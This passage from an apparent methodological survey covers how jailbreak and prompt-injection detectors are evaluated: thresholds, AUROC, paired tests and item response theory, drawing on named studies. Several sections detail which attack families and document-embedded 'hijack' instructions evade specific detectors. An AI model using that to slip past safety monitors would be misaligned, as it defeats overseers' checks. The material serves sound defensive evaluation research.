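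*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) applied the same 13 attack techniques to 620 harmful and 100 benign requests. General-purpose language models used as detectors had a lower median false-alarm rate on jailbreaks than specialised detectors, and a higher median hit rate on three of four datasets. False-alarm rates are imprecise for five psychological techniques, including role-play and appeals to authority, because each request gets only one of the five, leaving about 20 benign inputs per technique.

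Templates, encodings and translations can be applied to any request. An attack that searches until a judge rates the answer harmful has no natural stopping point on a harmless request. For these attacks, a researcher can take the suffix or framing found for a harmful request and add it to a harmless one on the same topic.

### Harm or form

Crossing harmful and harmless requests with plain and attacked versions gives four rates. Here are invented results for two detectors.

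| Detector | Harmful, plain | Harmful, attacked | Harmless, plain | Harmless, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 2% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 88% | 2% | 84% |

A test that used only harmful requests with the attack and harmless requests without it would put B slightly ahead. Testing both kinds of request with and without the attack shows that A responds to harm, while B responds to the form of the attack whatever the request. B may still suit an operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, which is the purpose of Prompt Guard. But B's 88% gives little reason to expect it to catch an unseen attack family with a different form.

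In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) made more than 5,000 jailbroken prompts from 990 benign, borderline and harmful ones.

| Detector | Harmful, plain | Harmful, jailbroken | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
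| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |

(The published table appears to have the headings for plain and jailbroken prompts the wrong way round. The breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching almost no plain requests.)

LLM Guard's results resemble detector B's. Mariaccia and colleagues also report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard had high false-alarm rates and separated benign from harmful prompts poorly, especially under attack. The near-zero rates in the last column therefore seem to apply only to plain benign prompts. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, which answered only whether a prompt was harmful, caught most of the plain requests.

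Harmful and harmless requests can also differ in length, vocabulary and topic, which makes the crossing harder to interpret. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, reduce these differences with about 520,000 pairs of closely matched requests. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer can produce passable twenty pound notes at home, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. They put both requests into the same jailbreak template or encoding, so a detector that recognises only the template does no better than chance at telling them apart.

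Matched pairs are hard to write well, even with heavy filtering. An automated check of Wu and Wei's labels flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Far more pairs also had the word "never" only in the harmful request than only in the harmless one, and rewriting halved that imbalance. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts harmful requests and benign counterparts into the same four role-play scenarios. One counterpart meant to be benign was still harmful, and another was malformed. Removing those two pairs changed the results by less than one percentage point, but the researchers had not independently validated the remaining pairs.

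### Recognising the dataset

If the benign and attacked inputs come from different datasets, a detector can inflate its score on a fixed-item test by recognizing the dataset, as probably happened in Fomin's cross-validation. Word choice can reveal the label even within a single dataset. Wu and Wei trained classifiers on only the words in each prompt and got AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets.

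A researcher may notice the problem only after adding benign inputs in the same format as the attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector on standalone prompts and then tested it on documents. It flagged nearly all of them, including the clean ones, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on documents with planted instructions. Fomin found a similar fault in a language model prompted to act as a security analyst. The model caught 93% of hidden instructions at an overall false-alarm rate of 18.9%, but it flagged 91.1% of clean emails from the BIPIA benchmark.

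Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make classifiers less dependent on particular datasets. The best raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points, and none closed the gap between that accuracy and the accuracy from ordinary cross-validation.

The fixed-item grid of Liang and colleagues could also have this problem, because its harmful items come from MM-SafetyBench and its benign ones from MM-Vet2. As a partial check, they scored harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics from a third benchmark. On LLaVA, the average scores for these subjects were between 0.029 and 0.113, close to the 0.104 for MM-Vet2, while every attack averaged at least 0.480. LoD therefore does not give high scores to every unfamiliar dataset. Testing whether it responds to the disguise or to the harm would require applying the same attacks to harmless requests.

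*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) compares every attack dataset with the same pool of benign inputs. This makes the attack datasets easier to compare, but a detector can still learn to recognise the pool. A better safeguard is to take harmful and harmless requests from the same source and apply every attack to both.

### Thresholds from curated prompts on real traffic

A carefully calibrated threshold can still fail when the traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on four models and twelve attack families. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use a model's internal signals, and the fifth is a windowed perplexity filter. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real users.

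On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% of benign prompts with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. On WildChat, thresholds set on Dolly gave a false alarm rate above the target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK's thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms, so the small calibration set was not the reason. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason is that their benign reference examples also include Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts tend to get low scores and the threshold ends up too low for real users.

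Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. On Llama-2, this brought false alarm rates on separate ToxicChat prompts to between 4.0% and 6.0% and changed the ranking of the detectors.

| Detector on Llama-2 | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Mean hit rate, Dolly threshold | Mean hit rate, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
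| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK was 19 points ahead of GradSafe with the Dolly thresholds and almost 13 points behind with the ToxicChat thresholds, although the attacked prompts and the detectors' scores were the same both times. MTK's apparent lead came from a threshold that allowed it three times as many false alarms on real users' prompts.

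### High AUROC and low hit rates

On the SAA suffix attack with Llama-2, MTK's hit rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attacked prompts' scores were bunched just below the ToxicChat threshold. If the scores of benign and attacked prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.942 would imply a hit rate of about 73% with 5.4% false alarms.

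The jump would move SAA from the second-lowest hit rate among the twelve families to the highest. Because a 5% threshold based on only 200 prompts can easily be off by two points, two researchers following the same procedure could reach opposite conclusions about this attack.

MTK also missed SAA on Llama-3, with a hit rate of 0.2% despite an AUROC of 0.918. The linear probe caught none of it on that model, and its AUROC was only 0.586. MTK ranked most SAA prompts above most benign ones, so a lower threshold could catch many of them but would also raise more false alarms. The probe's scores barely separated the two groups, so catching as many would have produced far more false alarms. LoD's case resembles MTK's, since it caught no MML inputs at 1% false alarms but had a high AUROC on that attack.

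In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal-signal detector with a model, at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a hit rate below 20% at the 5% setting.

Detector rankings can also change between a 1% and a 5% false-alarm rate. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher mean AUROC than the probe (0.962 vs. 0.938) and a higher mean hit rate at 5% false alarms (74.2% vs. 68.3%). But at 1%, the probe's hit rate was 41.6% and MTK's was 17.4%. No other internal-signal detector exceeded 41.6% at 1% false alarms on any model.

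The twelve families do not share the same requests, so differences between families may come partly from the items. Comparisons of detectors or thresholds on the same model avoid this problem because they use the same attacked prompts.

### Changing the reference examples

MTK's scores depend on a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate, and they averaged the results over three banks.

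| Model | SAA: original bank | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-shaped | Other families: original bank | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

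On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised the SAA hit rate from about zero to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families by 6 to 7 points. On Llama-2, the average for the other families fell about as much in the control, so the SAA-shaped examples may not have caused the drop. On Mistral, the new examples lowered the hit rate slightly on SAA and far more on everything else.

After such a change, SAA is no longer an unseen family for the detector. But even redrawing the reference bank at random moved the SAA hit rate on Mistral anywhere between 0% and 100% on the same test prompts, while the overall AUROC changed relatively little. The random seeds supplied with MTK ranked first of about 50 by mean AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results for several draws.

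### Confident misses at a frozen threshold

Biswas tested three released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, to see how they perform when an operator keeps an old threshold as the attacks change. Biswas set each detector's threshold for 1% false alarms on 399 benign standalone prompts, then kept it for other datasets. The table shows results for ordinary jailbreaks and for "hijack" instructions. Hijack instructions are hidden in documents and change the model's behaviour, for example by making it reply in emoji, without asking for anything harmful.

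| Detector | Jailbreaks: hit rate | Jailbreaks: false alarms | Hijacks: hit rate | Hijacks: false alarms | Hijacks: hit rate after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 86.4% | 1.3% | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 99.0% | 16.6% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 91.7% | 19.6% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 detected the same share of hijacks, but ProtectAI-v2 flagged clean documents more often than attacked ones. With thresholds reset using clean documents, all three detectors missed at least 96% of the hijacks. A different threshold cannot fix this, so the detectors need scores that better separate hijacks from clean documents.

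To find the cause, Biswas tested harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, each alone and inside a document. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 responded to harmful wording, giving harmful instructions average scores of 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside a document, and harmless-sounding ones 0.001 and 0.005. ProtectAI-v2 gave the harmless-sounding instructions 0.523 alone but 0.070 inside a document. Length did not cause this drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text around them and 0.600 with meaningless padding of the same length.

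A general language model used as a judge had a different problem, a frozen threshold that was stricter than intended. Its AUROC on hijacks was 0.909, but at that threshold it missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of clean documents. Lowering the threshold should catch more hijacks. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, but the AUROC alone does not show how many hijacks the judge would catch at a 1% false alarm rate.

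Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. If p is the detector's estimated probability that an input is an attack, and M is the set of missed attacks, the measure is

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M.

S was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses. The thresholds largely explain these high values. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so every miss had to score below 0.004 and S had to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the missed attacks typically scored well below the threshold. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch these misses, because the detector classifies them as benign with high confidence.

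A standard calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with how often attacks occur, can miss the problem. In the test for harmful instructions hidden in documents, only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input a probability of zero would have an error of about 0.072. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a similarly low error of 0.062 on all inputs, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907.

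### What a results table has to state

Readers can interpret a hit rate only if they know the details of the threshold and the benign inputs behind it. Tehabsim and colleagues report most of these details for MTK on Llama-2.

| Detail to report | MTK on Llama-2 |
|---|---|
| Benign inputs that set the threshold | About 1,000 ToxicChat prompts |
| Target false-alarm rate | 5% |
| Measured false-alarm rate on separate inputs | 5.4% of 500 ToxicChat prompts |
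| Hit rate for each family, with the number of inputs | AutoDAN 93.6% (500), SAA 11.4% (500), Zulu 3.4% (500) |
| AUROC for each family | AutoDAN 0.969, SAA 0.942, Zulu 0.902 |
| Results with other reference examples | SAA 4.0% on average over three banks |
| False alarms on harmless requests put through the same attacks | Not among the study's benign sets |

The table should also show whether the same threshold applied to every attack and whether the harmful and benign items came from the same source. Without the last row, a reader cannot tell whether the 93.6% for AutoDAN is due to the harmful requests or to AutoDAN's templates.

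## Separating item difficulty from detector quality

Suppose two detectors, A and B, have the same false-alarm rate and score the same 200 attacked inputs, each made from a different test item.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| A misses | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

A's hit rate is 160/200, or 80%, and B's is 136/200, or 68%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the 56 inputs where they disagree, since (40 − 16)/200 = 0.12.

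The 24 inputs that both detectors miss may be hard for any detector, or A and B may share a weakness. Telling these explanations apart takes more detectors, more attack families and a model of how detectors and families combine.

### How pairing sharpens a comparison

If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split departs from that:

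(40 − 16)² / (40 + 16) = 576/56 ≈ 10.3

Equally good detectors would produce a value this large only about 0.1% of the time.

The standard error can be found by scoring each input 1 if only A catches it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 56/200 − 0.12² = 0.2656, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.2656/200), or 0.036. If A and B had reached the same hit rates on two separate sets of 200 inputs, the standard error would have been √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200), or 0.043. Matching the paired precision with separate sets would take about 284 inputs for each detector.

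The general formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies to language models, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the detectors tend to miss the same items. Here both catch 60% of the inputs, compared with the 54.4% (0.80 × 0.68) expected if their results were independent. With the same hit rates, the standard error would fall to 0.023 if B caught only inputs that A also caught. It would rise to 0.050 if the detectors never missed the same input. That is larger than the standard error with separate sets, but it would still be correct for shared inputs.

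Repeated runs can help too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise caused by the choice of test questions from noise caused by variation in a model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

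Most detectors give the same score to the same input, so run-to-run noise in a detector test comes mainly from the attack. A generator that searches at random produces a different attacked input each time. In Miller's example, where the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging two runs per item cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

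### A model with an item effect

A whole grid of detectors, families and items needs a model with a term for each:

logit P(hit) = D_d + F_f + G_df + u_i

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so a logit of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Here are the terms, with invented values for one detector, one family and one item.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D_d (detector) | How readily detector d flags attacked inputs in general, at its threshold | 1.5 |
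| F_f (family) | How much easier family f is to catch than the average family, for all detectors | −0.5 |
| G_df (detector by family) | Detector d's particular strength or weakness against family f | −0.8 |
| u_i (item) | How much easier item i is to catch than the average item, whatever the attack or detector | −1.2 |

For an average item, the logit is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of a hit. For this harder item, the logit is −1.0 and the chance is 27%.

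Within a family, D_d + G_df determines which detector is better, because F_f and u_i are the same for every detector. If the G terms are large, the detector with the highest D can still be a poor choice against a particular family. D also depends on the threshold, so it can be used to compare quality only if the detectors have equal false-alarm rates.

Researchers usually treat the item effects as random draws from a normal distribution and estimate its spread, because they want to know about requests in general and the 100 on the list are only a sample. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends such models for experiments in which many people respond to the same pictures or words, and warns of substantial bias if the analysis ignores variation in either the people or the stimuli.

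### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, has a very similar equation. In its one-parameter form,

logit P(correct) = θ_d − b_i,

where θ_d is the examinee's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. If detectors take the exam, θ_d matches the detector term and b_i matches the item effect with its sign reversed.

The two-parameter form adds discrimination, a_i, which measures how sharply an item separates strong examinees from weak ones:

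logit P(correct) = a_i (θ_d − b_i)

If two detectors with abilities of 1 and −1 are tested on an item of difficulty 0 whose discrimination, a, is 0.5, they catch it with probabilities of 62% and 38%. If a is 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5%, so the item gives much better evidence about which detector is stronger. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

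These equations depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every θ and every b changes nothing. The researcher therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero. The pattern of hits and misses then identifies the remaining values. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a common procedure that starts with a rough ability for each system, such as its number of correct answers, and uses those abilities to estimate the item parameters. It then uses the item parameters to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps.

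They also warn that the results depend on which systems and items are in the data. Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory*, by contrast, list independence from the sample of participants as an advantage of the method. Both can be right, because the independence holds only if the model fits. That requires all the examinees to differ along the same scale, and detectors may not. A request full of rare chemical names could be easy for six perplexity filters and hard for six guard models, so its difficulty would depend on which detectors were tested. Even for language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three underlying abilities, and a single one explained only 47% of the variance between the models they tested.

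Ranking detectors doesn't require item response theory if every detector is tested on every item. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated tests in which the true ranking was known. When every system faced every item, simple averages recovered that ranking perfectly. In a simulation of eight security products and six attack types, a third of the combinations were missing and some products faced mostly easy attacks. The averages had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while item response theory still recovered it exactly. Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model that the method fits, so the method would probably do worse on real data.

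### Difficulty from a handful of detectors

Within each attack family, testing six detectors on 400 items gives 400 results per detector but only six per item. Under the one-parameter model, each detector adds at most 1/4 to the information about an item's difficulty, so the standard error with m detectors is at least 2/√m, or 0.82 logits for six detectors. An item with an estimated hit rate of 50% for an average detector could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 17% to 83%.

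Large panels give much more consistent estimates of difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from two separate groups of 500 language models, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.992. Discrimination is harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated their discrimination again in the other. The second estimates were only 28% as high as the first on AdvBench and 38% as high on HarmBench. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

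Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates with the one-parameter model. But they chose models from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters to cover a wide range of abilities, and ran each one up to 32 times per item. A detector with fixed outputs gives the same yes or no for an attacked input however often it runs. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that querying the same model again may reduce noise but doesn't add an independent respondent.

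Detectors can still be compared well when estimates of item difficulty are noisy. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats language models as graders of students' answers. Its recovery check gave correlations of at least 0.998 for the graders' abilities but about 0.90 for the difficulty of the answers.

The noise makes it risky to label items "hard". If a researcher labels an item hard because most of six detectors missed it, and then compares those six detectors on the hard items, each miss counts twice, once in the labelling and once in the comparison. Labelling the items with one group of detectors and comparing a different group avoids this.

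### An item can be hard under one attack and easy under another

The item effect u_i is the same for every family, but an attack may change which items are hard. Suppose 50 of 100 items are blunt requests, such as "Who is the murderer in the novel?", and 50 are veiled, such as "Whose alibi turns out to be false?" Two detectors each score all 100 items twice, once with a suffix added and once after a language model has reworded them. The hit rates in this example are invented.

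| Items | Suffix: A | Suffix: B | Rewording: A | Rewording: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 blunt requests | 96% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 50 veiled requests | 64% | 60% | 60% | 74% |
| All 100 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 72% |

Detector A leads by 10 points on suffixes and trails by 22 on rewordings. The detector-by-family term can describe that reversal, but not A's results within each column. With a suffix, blunt requests are easier for A than veiled ones, but after rewording they are harder.

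Because both families use the same items, a difference in item mix can't explain the swap, but the mix still affects the swap's size. A's hit rate would be 46 points lower on rewordings than on suffixes if 80% of the shared items were blunt, but 14 points lower if 20% were. Both figures would come from a valid fixed-item comparison, but each would apply only to its own list of requests.

Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, make the same point with invented ratings of ice cream and cake. Both desserts come in the same three flavours, so the flavours correspond to test items and the desserts to attack families. The data come in two versions, both with average ratings of 6.7 for ice cream and 4.0 for cake. Ice cream is rated higher in every flavour in the first version, but in the second it is rated much higher in two flavours and lower in the third.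 A standard test on each person's average ratings gives p = 0.001 for both versions. A model that treats the flavours as a sample gives p = 0.019 for the first and p = 0.180 for the second.

A researcher can add item-by-family and item-by-detector terms to the model. A three-way term, for an item that is hard only for one detector under one family, can't be distinguished from noise when the grid has only one result per cell. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across benchmarks and languages, leaves out its three-way term for this reason. Running a randomised attack several times on each item would give each cell several results. Rerunning a fixed template produces the same input, so it adds no new information.

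Sun and colleagues give a way to estimate how much the mix of easy and hard items could matter within one family. Difficulty is on a scale from 0 to 1, and W is the average distance that the items would have to move along it to match the mix the operator cares about. If the gap between two systems changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the test list differs from the gap on the target mix by at most L × W. For example, if L is 0.5 and W is 0.10, the error is at most 5 points, so a 12-point lead can't turn into a deficit. Relative to an even spread of difficulty, W was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks they examined. However, an operator has to estimate L, and the difficulty scale is uncertain when there are few detectors.

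### Difficulty also moves with the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold may not lower every logit by the same amount, because scores can bunch together, as MTK's did on SAA. If the drop were uniform, the detector term would account for it and the order of the items would stay the same.

Changing the detectors' thresholds can also change which item looks harder. Suppose two detectors both give item X a score of 0.60, while one gives item Y 0.90 and the other gives it 0.30. With both thresholds at 0.50, both detectors catch X but only one catches Y, so Y looks harder. Raising both thresholds to 0.70 makes X look harder, because neither detector catches X and one still catches Y.

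Jeckeln and colleagues describe this problem in tests that ask whether two photographs show the same person. People who answer "different" whenever they are unsure get more of the different-person pairs right and more of the same-person pairs wrong, which makes the different-person pairs look easier than they are. The researchers avoided this by showing three photographs and asking which was the odd one out, so a general tendency to answer "same" or "different" could not affect the result.

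In a detector test, a researcher can replace each hit or miss with the share of benign inputs that score below the attacked input. This measure of difficulty doesn't depend on a threshold, and its average over all attacked inputs is the AUROC. An operator still has to choose a threshold, so difficulty at that threshold also matters.

### Difficulty as the ease of getting a harmful answer

Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a simpler item-effects model to their genetic search attack. They ran the search three times, from independent random starts, on each of 100 harmful behaviours, against seven safeguards and against the undefended model. The outcome was whether an attempt obtained a harmful answer:

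logit P(success) = a_d + u_i

On Vicuna, the behaviour effects had a standard deviation of 2.73. An attack with a 50% chance of succeeding on an average behaviour would have a 94% chance on one a standard deviation easier. In the logistic model, the remaining randomness has a variance of π²/3, so the behaviours account for 2.73²/(2.73² + π²/3), or about 69%, of the total variance.

Shared difficulty makes safeguards appear to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ averaged 0.585. When they held constant how often each behaviour had succeeded against undefended Vicuna, the average fell by 71%, to 0.171. They also calculated that φ would be 0.487, or 83% of the observed value, if difficulty were the only thing the safeguards shared.

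These shares are specific to the model and the attack.

| Target and attack | Share of variance due to behaviour | Reduction in φ after holding difficulty constant |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, genetic search | 69% | 71% |
| Vicuna, rewording by a language model | 39% | 48% |
| Llama-2, genetic search | 50% | 34% |

As a second reference point, pairs of repeated runs of the genetic search against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average φ of 0.620. Two safeguards whose failures correlate at about 0.6 are therefore no more alike than two runs of the same attack without a safeguard. The highest φ for any pair of safeguards was 0.646, for the two activation probes, and the uncertainty interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide. Two sets of automated judgments of the same responses had a φ of 0.926, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack rather than the judge.

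One pair of runs is a poor basis for this reference. On Llama-2, the three pairs of runs gave φ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.504, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. The third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that. The undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, so a few different outcomes between runs could change φ a lot.

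"Difficulty" in this study means how hard it is to get a harmful answer, not how hard it is to detect an attack. The test on shared prompts shows the difference. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of 800 prompts, so their outcomes recorded only whether Vicuna gave a harmful answer and had a φ of 1.000 with each other. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, yet its outcomes had a φ of 0.965 with those of the undefended model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed to get a harmful answer anyway.

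On Vicuna, the guard model blocked nearly all the fluent prompts and no other safeguard blocked any, so the behaviours would have explained very little of the variation if the outcome had been whether a safeguard blocked the prompt. In a detector test, the researcher would have to fit the statistical model to the detectors' flags, so the 69% can't be used to estimate how much items matter there.

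Even the behaviours that easily produced harmful answers were only partly the same for both attacks. Against undefended Vicuna, the language model's rewordings succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts, and the genetic search succeeded in 61 of the 67 matching attempts. If the two attacks had found unrelated behaviours easy, the genetic search would have succeeded in about 50.

### New items and new families

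An average hit rate over six attack families can support a claim about new requests under those families or a claim about a seventh family. A test with 400 items gives good evidence for the first claim, but its sample for the second is six families.

Psycholinguists call a related mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment in which two researchers compare how people respond to nouns and verbs, each using a few randomly chosen words of each type. Both get statistically significant results, but in opposite directions, because the results depend on which words they chose. Chang and Lane explain that if the analysis ignores the variation between words, the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of people grows. A researcher who adds test items but no new attack families has the same problem when predicting how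 a detector will do on a new family.

For a grid with 400 items and six families, the variance of the average hit rate is

σ_F²/6 + σ_I²/400 + σ_R²/2,400,

where σ_F² is the variance between families, σ_I² the variance between items, and σ_R² everything else. Suppose the hit rate is 75%, the standard deviation is 15 points between families and 20 points between items, and the remaining variance is 0.125. These are the standard errors for different analyses and designs.

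| Analysis or design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2,400 attacked inputs treated as independent | 0.9 points |
| New items, same six families | 1.2 points |
| New items and new families | 6.2 points |
| New items and new families, with 800 items | 6.2 points |
| New items and new families, with 12 families | 4.5 points |

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives a shortcut for data in equal-sized groups: treating the results as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. Each family here has 400 inputs and ρ is 0.12, so the factor is about 49 and the true standard error is about seven times the one calculated by assuming independence.

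Different versions of the same item form groups too. MGSM, a mathematics test, resembles a fixed-item grid because it contains the same 250 questions in several languages, 2,500 in all. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 as independent and 1.62 points when grouping the translations of each question.

To estimate uncertainty over items, a researcher can resample them:

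1. Draw as many items as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each draw, take every attacked version of the item, every repeated run and every detector's result.
3. Recompute the hit rates and the differences between them.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping all the versions together preserves the pairing and the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases for the same reason. If the researcher chose the threshold using a small benign set, they should also resample that set and recompute the threshold each time.

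For uncertainty over families, the steps are similar:

1. Draw as many families as the test contains, with replacement.
2. For each draw, take all the family's generators and all their results on the fixed items.
3. Recompute each detector's average over the drawn families.
4. Repeat, and report the middle 95%.

Six families allow only 462 different resamples, and the resulting interval is usually too narrow. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that methods for grouped data can be unreliable in small samples. It is better to report each family's result as well, and to calculate the interval from the family averages with a t distribution, which accounts for the small number of families.

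Such an interval can be wide. In Liang and colleagues' grid, their detector LoD had a higher AUROC on LLaVA than HiddenDetect for all five attacks that shared items. The gaps ranged from 0.028 to 0.638 and averaged 0.189. If each attack counts as one family, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from −0.13 to 0.50. Winning on all five is still evidence for LoD, but if the two detectors were equally good, one of them would win all five 1 time in 16.

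These calculations treat the families as a random sample of the attacks an operator will face. Researchers more often choose well-known attacks with public code, and an attacker will look for a family that the detector misses. Even a wide interval may therefore be too optimistic.

A researcher can account for both sources of uncertainty by resampling items and families independently, as in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). If a resample contains an item three times and a family twice, the result for that combination counts six times. In *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, Owen and Eckles (2011) compare this with a simpler method, which resamples individual results as if they were independent. On a large set of film ratings, the simpler method understated the contribution of differences between films to the variance by a factor of about 56,200. For a grid of 400 items and six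 families, it would understate the families' contribution by a factor of 400. No resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed data, and resampling both factors independently tends to overstate it. The overstatement is usually small, but it can reach a factor of three when most of the variation comes from particular combinations of item and family.

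## When the comparison breaks down

A fixed-item comparison assumes that each test item makes the same request under every attack, and that only the attack changes. The comparison can fail even if the detector has never seen the items or closely related attacks, and the benign inputs match the attacked ones. For some items, an attack may produce an input that is unusable or no longer conveys the original request. The attacks may also differ in strength, and researchers disagree about which attacked inputs a detector should catch.

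### Attacks that lose the request

A language model told to disguise "Who is the murderer in the novel?" might produce "How do detective novels usually end?" The new question is harmless, so a detector is right to let it through, but the results table counts this as a miss.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the inputs that keep the original request and 10% of those that have lost it. If one attack loses the request 5% of the time and another loses it 30% of the time, the measured hit rates are 86% and 66%, even though the detector is equally good against both. Suffixes and most templates include the request word for word, so this problem mainly affects rewording attacks, making them look harder to detect than they are.

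*HarmTransform* (2025), which uses a debate between language models to disguise harmful requests, treats drifted outputs as noise and recommends excluding them. It measures drift with a preservation rate,

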